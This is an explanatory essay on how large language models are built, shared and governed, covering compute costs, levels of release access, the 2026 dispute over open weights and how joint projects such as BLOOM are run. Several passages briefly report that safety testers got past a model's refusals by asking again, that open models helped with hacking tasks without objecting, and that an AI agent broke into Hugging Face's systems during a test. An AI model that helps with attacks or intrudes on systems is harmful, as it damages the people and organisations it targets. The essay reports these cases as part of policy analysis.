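# Collaboration and control in the democratisation of large language model development

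## What it takes to build a frontier-scale language model, and what can be shared

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and anyone who has all of them can run and alter the model.

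Training a frontier-scale language model, meaning one trained with close to as much computing power as the strongest models of the day, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few organisations can pay for that alone, so universities, companies, governments and volunteer groups share what they have. Some publish finished models for others to build on. Others pool data or machines, or run a project together from the start. But a model strong enough to be worth sharing may also be good at attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and a developer who has handed out copies has little control over what happens to them.

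### The stages of building a model

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published an unusually complete record of its work, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (also called parameters).

Building a model starts with data. The institute assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it, mostly web pages, academic papers and computer code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) assumes four bytes a token and puts the smaller model's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Some developers use far more text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

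Pretraining comes next and takes most of the final run's computing time. The computers pass the text through the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each one so that the model gives the correct next token a slightly higher probability. For Olmo 3, the institute added a shorter round of training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then another on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but works poorly as an assistant.

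Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a right result. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open projects, also places measures against harmful output at this stage. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens for it, less than one per cent of the size of its pretraining mix.

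Developers test throughout this process. To compare data mixes without training a large model on each, the institute trained small models of up to a billion weights. Models that small often score no better than chance on hard questions, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, which rises long before the model starts to get questions right. It also tested the large model between stages. The last step is release, when the developer may keep the model on its own servers or publish it. Other people then fine-tune a published model (train it further on a small amount of new data), compress it, or train smaller models on its outputs.

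### What it costs

Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A rule of thumb gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Predicting a token takes two, because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

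Each of the institute's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for training) processed 1,960 tokens a second, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second by the same rule. At that rate, the run should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took roughly 980,000. Ettinger and colleagues mention crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run from going at full speed.

The rule needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many interchangeable parts, called experts. Only the weights that a token passes through count towards the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that each token uses only about 38 billion of them. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule then gives 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far from the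 2.9 × 10²⁴ that the paper gets from more detailed formulas. Using all 671 billion weights would make the result nearly eighteen times too high.

Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, with 47 days for pretraining and its two follow-up rounds and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the same hourly price to calculate a cost of $5.576 million for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Efficiency varies a great deal. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's figure with the 30.84 million GPU-hours used for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of the same year with comparable or worse performance. Models have grown since. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest model with publicly downloadable weights as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

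All these figures cover only the cost of the final run, and DeepSeek states in its report that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours of training and development for the Olmo 3 family, of which 82 per cent went on experiments, comparisons of settings and failed runs. That count excludes another 4.9 million hours, on a different kind of chip, spent generating machine-written training data. At $2 an hour, the 8.34 million hours cost nearly $17 million, of which the final runs account for about $3 million. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing costs at three major AI companies.

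A developer's knowledge of what failed may be the most expensive thing it owns, and it is also among the cheapest to share. A group that adopts a published recipe avoids many of the failures, but not all. Ettinger and colleagues had to search again for good post-training settings for their base model, because no theory yet predicts them.

### What developers can share

Weights are the most complete thing to share, since the recipient gets the result of the whole process without paying for it. Data lets others train their own models or inspect what went into an existing one. Code and tools save engineering work. Tests let separate groups compare results, and know-how (recipes, records of failed runs, advice) reduces the number of experiments others need to run. Computing power differs from the rest because lending it creates no copy, so the owner can stop lending at any time. Linåker and colleagues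 sort the collaborations they studied in nearly the same way, into models, data, software, evaluation, compute and community.

People who can download a model may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the price of the GPUs needed to run DeepSeek-V3 on one's own premises at $256,000 or more, excluding servers. Renting costs less at first, and much smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a sister model of DeepSeek-V3, run on a personal computer.

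An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its developer publishes the data and training code. "Open source" is a stricter term, at least under version 1.0 of the definition from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open source software. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open source network, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among well-known models that do not meet this definition and the earlier OLMo models among those that do.

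The definition requires information about the training data but not always the data itself, which has annoyed people who want a stricter standard. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that training data is to a neural network what source code is to ordinary software, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. An article on All Things Open responds that European copyright exceptions allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them, and that requiring developers to publish all their data would rule out open source models trained on medical records. This response is legally sound, but an outsider would still need the data itself to check whether a particular hazardous document was in the training set.

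The difference matters for safety work. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, for helpful or harmful purposes, but rebuilding it without a dangerous subject in its training also requires the data and the code.

### Levels of access

Between secrecy and full publication there are several stopping places. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges them in six levels.

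| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Larger versions over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | A chat window or similar | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
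| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release fits poorly in this table because it is a timetable that could end at any of the later levels. A chat window and an API have separate rows, but both keep the model on the developer's servers, so both are "hosted access" in the wider sense. The big step is from hosted access to letting people download the model.

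### Four meanings of democratisation

People who favour wider sharing often speak of democratising AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four aims that the term covers. Democratising use means letting more people work with AI products. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build them, as over a thousand volunteers did with BLOOM. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for instance through a binding promise by AI firms to give away part of their profits if those profits reach about one per cent of world output. Democratising governance means giving people affected by AI a say in decisions about it, for example through public hearings or assemblies chosen by lot. Joint model-building mainly concerns development, though every such project also has to settle who makes the decisions.

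These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would be very useful to pharmaceutical researchers and hardly anyone else, but which could find new poisons with small changes. If a citizens' assembly hears the evidence and votes to restrict the tool, governance becomes more democratic while use and development become less so. Seger and colleagues would side with the assembly, because they think wider access is good only where it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. Readers who think free inquiry has value whatever a majority prefers will not fully agree. But it is hard to dispute their narrower point that making a model available to everyone is one possible outcome of a democratic decision, not a substitute for one.

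### Control, and what publication does to it

The drug tool has a safety-relevant capability, meaning an ability that could cause serious harm if misused. Such abilities are chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, or autonomous action, where a system carries out long tasks with no person directing each step. Many are also useful, so developers often leave them in the model and add safeguards, such as training it to refuse requests, filtering requests or closing accounts.

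A developer controls a model by deciding who gets it, limiting what it can do, seeing how it is used, and withdrawing it. With hosted access, the developer can do all four by turning customers away, filtering requests, keeping records, and closing an account or the whole service. This control is imperfect, since users share passwords and find ways round filters, but the developer can still act on problems it discovers.

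Publishing the weights ends three of these powers. The developer no longer decides who gets the model, because every recipient can make copies for others. Even a selective release may not preserve this control. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues recount that the weights were on a public file-sharing network within about a week. The developer also cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. It cannot recall copies either, so a flaw discovered later remains in every copy that its owner does not replace.

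A developer that releases a model's weights keeps some power to limit what the model can do. Downloaded copies do not include the filters on the developer's servers, but limits built into the weights remain, whether the developer left material out of the training data or trained the model to refuse. Recipients can try to undo these limits, and Solaiman notes that downloading makes safety controls easier to erode or disable. How much of a limit remains depends on how much further training it withstands.

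Withholding a model's weights does not guarantee that others can't reproduce it if the know-how is public. Google researchers published a technique for cloning a visual style in generated images but withheld the code because they feared people would use it to mislead viewers. According to Seger and colleagues, one person got the technique working on the image generator Stable Diffusion eleven days later and published the code.

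## Deciding what to share, with whom and when

A developer with a finished model has to decide how much access to give others. It can widen access later but can't narrow it again, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. But while it waits, people who would have used the weights go without them. There is also much less reason to wait once somebody else has published an equally capable model. Much of the decision therefore depends on how long that usually takes, which researchers have measured.

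### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The Wire China reported that within a day it had replaced Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at the top of a widely watched ranking for website coding. Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so hardly anyone can run it at home, but a large company or a government can. American officials were already discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

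A group of companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at launch, including Microsoft, Palantir and the chip maker Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, the main website for downloading models. Anthropic had not signed. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but ask governments not to prohibit open weights for that reason. Signing does not commit a company to publishing anything. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and it signed soon after *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) described both companies as wary of open models.

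Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and companies that sell hosted access gain if new rules burden competitors who give their models away. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that hosted-access companies could benefit from regulation in this way.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He added that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He wants limits on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently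 capable model, open or closed. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. That omission matters because, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

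### Arguments for publishing weights

The signatories' broadest argument is that power becomes concentrated if a few companies hold all the advanced models, because everyone else then depends on those companies' prices, rules and security. Alexander adds that an open model is the only kind a user can really own, because a hosted model comes with whatever restrictions the company chooses.

But publishing weights spreads the use of a model much further than the ability to build one. Alexander notes that people with an open model still can't improve on it as a frontier company could. Open models also come from rather few developers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that, by February 2026, 69 per cent of new fine-tuned versions started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has democratised use and some development, in Seger and colleagues'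 terms, but not governance, because it alone decides how to train Qwen. It still has less power over users than a company selling hosted access, because it can't switch off their copies.

One argument for releasing a model's weights is that it makes users more independent of the developer. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, recounts that an American export-control directive temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A customer using downloaded weights would have been able to keep working. Such a customer can also keep its data on its own machines and rely on the model not to change overnight, but it still needs someone to publish the next version. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later began to back away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards them.

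Open models are usually cheaper as well. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that they can be up to 50 times cheaper for many routine tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared costs on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 for each task that both it and DeepSeek V4-Pro reliably solved, about 45 times the DeepSeek model's 28 cents. The gap was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12. These low prices appeal to attackers as much as to anyone else. They may also be hard to sustain. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight developers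 struggle to raise money for a product they give away.

Another argument is that outsiders can inspect an open model and find faults that its developer missed or concealed. AISI confirms that some safety research, including its own, requires the weights. The signatories compare this with open source software, where public inspection has made programs more secure. But software users install repairs because they want to be safe, whereas a criminal using an open-weight model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Amodei also doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. A developer could give the weights only to selected researchers, but the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after Meta shared them this way.

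The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Their best example is from July 2026, when an AI agent built on OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. According to Nvidia, the closed AI services used in the investigation could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers and blocked some of the investigators' work. Hugging Face then reportedly ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Nvidia has an interest in this account, and its Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share security tools, uses it as a leading example. But the investigators needed a model that would not refuse their requests, and the developer of a closed model could also offer that to defenders it had checked.

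Amodei answers that attack and defence are not equally easy in every field. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wants tests to settle the question. Neither he nor the signatories offer measurements of this.

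### Arguments for holding weights back

The case against publication is that the developer loses control over the copies, including their safeguards. Recent tests suggest that these safeguards are often weak even before anyone removes them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI later tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reported that the model helped with attacks without objecting.

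The signatories reply that closed models fail too. The agent that entered Hugging Face ran on closed models, and state-linked attackers used Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign, from scouting targets to stealing data. But Anthropic could discover and describe that campaign because Claude runs on servers where someone keeps records, and nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model.

These risks are hard to remove without losing the benefits, because both come from the same properties. A hospital may want a model whose supplier can't read patient records or withdraw the service, but the same protections would help a criminal hide his requests and keep his access.

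Alexander calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would not put political effort into a ban now. In his view, governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened. He expects criminals to use open models to hack companies and cause billions of dollars in damage, which will lead to a ban long before the internet collapses. He expects the same in biology, where most attackers have been incompetent. He thinks AI will make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that even the smaller increase would cause a panic.

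Alexander's strongest argument against his own plan is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a very large attack may become possible before any small one happens. Open weights pose another problem, because a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave the copies that made the disaster possible in circulation. A useful warning therefore has to come before anyone publishes a model that capable, most likely from a closed model that reaches that level earlier. Alexander counts on closed models being about six months ahead.

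### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in general ability between open-weight models and the world's best, using an index that combines many tests. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This method favours open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in just 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

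AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. AISI trusts the simulations less because it has fewer of them, and they contain no human defenders. An October 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

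| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

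The table does not show a steady trend, and the two organisations use different tests. Epoch also gives two reasons why its figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and companies with closed models sometimes do not release their strongest ones.

The gap also varies by subject. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reported that Kimi K3 came third on one broad index of ability, and Axios took the model's release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Shortly before, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, so its good results in other areas did not refute his claim.

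Chinese developers lead in open weights. Lambert and Brand found that downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. Download counts exaggerate use, especially of small models, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. But Chinese models also lead in fine-tuned versions and in the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The best Chinese open models have also outperformed the best American ones since late 2024, though by a smaller margin.

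The strongest open models therefore stay in circulation even if an American developer withholds its weights. Hedlin concludes that the United States should fund safer open models of its own by promising tens of billions of dollars to developers who meet set standards of performance and safety. This could draw ordinary users to the safer models, but it would do less about malicious users, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

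### What a delay buys

Suppose a company finishes a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in common software, and offers hosted access from 1 January. If it publishes the weights the same day, attackers and defenders start together. If it withholds them, and another developer publishes an equal model four to seven months later, defenders have until some time between May and August. How much this helps depends on how fast they work:

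**months of exposure = months defenders need − months of lag**

The result can't fall below zero. A software company that needs three months to find its flaws, fix them and get the fixes to customers finishes in time. A hospital group that needs nine months to replace old equipment remains exposed for two to five months, rather than nine. This assumes that the safeguards on the hosted version hold, because attackers who can get round them don't have to wait for the weights.

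During the delay, companies could run the new model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds. Security firms could study the traces its attacks leave. Other organisations could install updates, separate their networks and check backups. AISI, which describes the delay as preparation time, repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to strengthen such basics and to use AI in defence. Some of this work requires access to the model, so a developer that gives no one access wastes part of the delay. The people who maintain widely used software are the obvious ones to give access to first.

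A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so users are at risk until they have the update. According to Epoch's page, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The same delay helps much less in biology. If a defence takes two years to prepare, four to seven months is less than a third of the time needed. AISI also warns against applying its estimate of the lag to anything other than hacking. For biological dangers, it makes more sense to keep the capability out of the model altogether.

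Delay also leaves ordinary users without the weights for the same four to seven months, and they may pay more for hosted access. Once an equally capable open model exists, withholding the weights protects the public much less, and a developer that still withholds them probably has commercial reasons.

### Whether the lag would stay the same

The time followers take to catch up can vary, although the example treats it as fixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now from how long the followers will need to reach today's leaders. Epoch and AISI measured the first. A developer deciding whether to withhold needs a forecast of the second, and the two are equal only if progress continues at the same pace. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made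 some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

The lag may also depend on how much the leaders share. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close. They probably don't invent faster, since testing new ideas takes a lot of computing. They do copy the leaders, and copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. But large companies also copy from small ones, so copying favours the followers less clearly than distillation does. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing followers need several-fold.

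If that is right, a company that withholds its weights but sells its model's answers to everyone helps shorten its own lead. It could restrict its strongest models to selected customers, as Epoch suggests, which should lengthen that lead. If those customers are mainly defenders, they get more time to prepare and the model they need to do so.

People disagree about how much distillation contributes to the abilities of Chinese models. Amodei says it can bring them to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic has told a US Senate committee that operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, which Alibaba denies. But Interconnects argues that distillation from American models contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Amodei's company sells the models being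 copied and Lambert, who works at Interconnects, campaigns for American open models. No public measurement has resolved the disagreement. If Interconnects is right, restricting access to closed models would give defenders little extra time.

A developer that normally publishes its weights needs to measure its lead over the next-best open model instead, because that is what people would otherwise use. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those two Opus models about two and a half months apart, so Z.ai moved open models forward by roughly that much when it published GLM-5.2. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out.

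The argument that somebody else will publish anyway is therefore partly self-fulfilling. It may be true for each developer alone, but if all of them act on it, they produce the short lag they cite as a reason. If the few leading open developers held back together, the lag would grow. Amodei says safety tests would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because that is in its own interest. Without such an agreement, a single developer can reasonably assume a lag of four to seven months for hacking, as long as it rechecks the figure before each release.

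### Questions to ask before sharing

Data, code, tests and know-how raise the same issues as weights, though often with easier answers. For each item, a developer can ask these questions in order:

1. What could a recipient do with it that they can't do already? A program for removing duplicate web pages adds no dangerous ability, and the developer can simply publish it. The extra danger, or marginal risk, is harder to judge for a strong model.
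2. What else would a recipient need to cause harm? Code for training a frontier-scale model is of little use without thousands of chips. Finished weights need far less, and a detailed set of test questions on making a pathogen might need nothing more than a reader.
3. Who needs it, and would something narrower serve them? A researcher may need the weights, but a company checking its own software may only need hosted access. A partner short of chips can borrow computing time.
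4. Can the developer take it back? If not, tests for dangerous capabilities have to come before release.
5. When would others publish something equal, and would this release bring that date forward? A published recipe can shorten the lag even if the weights stay private.
6. What will defenders do during a delay, and which of them have agreed to do it? If none have, the delay mostly postpones the harm.
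7. When will the developer decide again? It should set a date, and also reconsider if an equal open model appears or a test reveals a new danger.

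## Organising a joint project and its decisions

When universities, companies and volunteers build a model together, they first have to agree on which of them will answer these questions, which a company working alone can answer itself. Even projects with a thousand contributors have tended to leave the largest decisions to one organisation.

The best evidence on how joint projects are organised and make decisions comes from Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from the 250 most downloaded text models built on a widely adapted base model. That list contained no community-led projects, so they added several they already knew. Their sample therefore favours well-known projects that succeeded, and they interviewed only developers, who may remember their own projects too favourably.

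### Who takes part at each stage

Linåker and colleagues found people collaborating in six domains. Some of these have room for many more people than others. A Swahili speaker can write test questions without knowing how the model works, and one bad question does little harm. But a change to the model's design affects every later step, so whoever makes it has to understand the whole training run. At the SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish non-profit, volunteers gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey on toxic text, but an internal team did most of the training. One of its developers said that involving 300 people in training would be "very unoptimized".

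Participation widens once a model is released. Pretraining needs experts and chips, so developers choose their partners. A developer at the Allen Institute for AI explained that partners must agree on a collaboration before work starts, because it changes which experiments they run. Post-training is nearly as closed, although Hugging Face gave a few startups an unfinished version of its small model SmolLM to test. After release, anyone with the weights can join in. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a post-training dataset, outside developers used it on more than 130 models within three months.

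Most contributors therefore join after the decisions that are hardest to reverse have been made. They can retrain their own copy of a model, but they had no say in what data the original was trained on or whether to publish it.

### Five ways of running a project

Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five organisational models.

| Organisational model | Examples | Who has the last word |
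|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | The Allen Institute's Olmo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, though donors and partners have influence |
| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group at the non-profit |
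| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | The company, when the volunteers can't agree |

A company can ask its users for advice and then ignore it. It can also use a licence to keep some control over a model after releasing it. Meta, for instance, requires developers who adapt Llama to include "Llama" in the names of their own models.

Research institutes move more slowly. AI Singapore, which belongs to a university, signs a contract for most outside contributions. Its developers complain of bureaucracy, but the contracts record who supplied what, which helps if someone later questions a dataset.

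In OpenGPT-X, ten German organisations led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS divided the work in a grant agreement. TU Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. Each partner knows its job under such an agreement, but the partners have to renegotiate if they discover halfway through that they left something out.

At EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, staff make the decisions on the two main software libraries, because thousands of people rely on them and a careless change would break their work. Outside these libraries, volunteers can start and lead their own projects.

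A sponsor can be hard to classify as a company or a non-profit. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a family of multilingual models from Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, and the study lists Aya under both headings. Neither arrangement gives volunteers a final vote on the main model, so the difference matters less to them than one might expect.

### BigScience and BLOOM

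BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, tried harder than most to share decisions among its contributors. In late 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face began talking to the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs, about what it could offer AI research. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the discussions soon settled on a very large language model, because companies were training such models privately and outside researchers had no oversight. A French public grant supplied the computing time.

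Hugging Face sent 200 to 300 personal invitations and then opened the project to everyone. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published results for only 365 of them. They mapped 308 of these contributors to 38 countries of residence. Linåker and colleagues report 66 countries, presumably because they count everyone who registered.

Participants joined working groups, which grew in number from ten to 30 and covered subjects from engineering to law and carbon emissions. The project made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Members also adopted an ethical charter that committed them to shared values such as inclusivity and openness. They did this through a questionnaire, which left less room for argument than a meeting but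 reached people who had no time for meetings.

The resulting model has 176 billion parameters. According to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, its training data came to 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Training used about 366 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

**6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP**

BLOOM used a little over a third of the pretraining compute of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 170 for Olmo 3. By later standards, it was far too large for the amount of training text.

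BigScience still achieved a good deal. Le Scao and colleagues write that, before BigScience began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models. The project published a model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, under a licence that restricts some uses, and produced at least 16 research papers. It also trained people, and contributors later took its code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

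BigScience was less successful at sharing decisions. The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, and reaching consensus was slow. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee" and that this seemed a poor way to govern research. Akiki and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, judge the method less harshly but doubt that the project would have accomplished as much without the company's help.

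BigScience never became a legal entity, so company employees could often volunteer without much formal approval, but the project could not pay contributors or buy licences for data. In a survey at the end of the project, participants rated communication between groups much lower than communication within them, and most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering. Only 24 people replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the hundreds who registered and then stopped taking part.

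Akiki and colleagues also concede that a far smaller group could have trained a multilingual model. The project included more people to widen the range of those shaping the model, and this worked while the project lasted. After it ended in 2022, members kept collaborating, but less intensively, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023).

### Apertus, Marin and the Nemotron Coalition

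A permanent public institution can keep improving a model after its first release, as happened with Apertus. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on text in more than 1,800 languages. They released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first version was well behind the strongest models of its time, as BLOOM would have been by then, but the Swiss institutions kept working on it and released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Anyone may adapt Apertus, while its three developers decide what goes into the next version.

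Marin, which Linåker and colleagues describe as an "open lab", goes further by making the whole research and development process visible from the first day. Contributors propose changes on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and others review them in public. Outsiders can learn from experiments as they happen, including those that fail. BigScience also worked largely in the open, but it asked people to join groups and follow many separate discussions, which latecomers found confusing. Marin's public record of each change should make it easier to catch up.

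Linåker and colleagues recommend experimenting with Marin's approach, but Marin was not among their 14 projects, so they have no evidence on how it settles disagreements. Public review lets everyone see a decision, but somebody still has to accept or reject the change. Openness from the first day also affects safety, because a project that publishes its weights during training has no later release to hold back. It therefore has to deal with dangerous material before training starts.

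Companies have formed consortia too. Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition in March, with eight founding members including Mistral AI, Cursor and Perplexity. Nvidia and Mistral were to develop a base model on Nvidia's cloud computers, and the other members were to supply data, tests and expertise, mainly for post-training. Nvidia promised to publish the model and said it would base its Nemotron 4 family on it.

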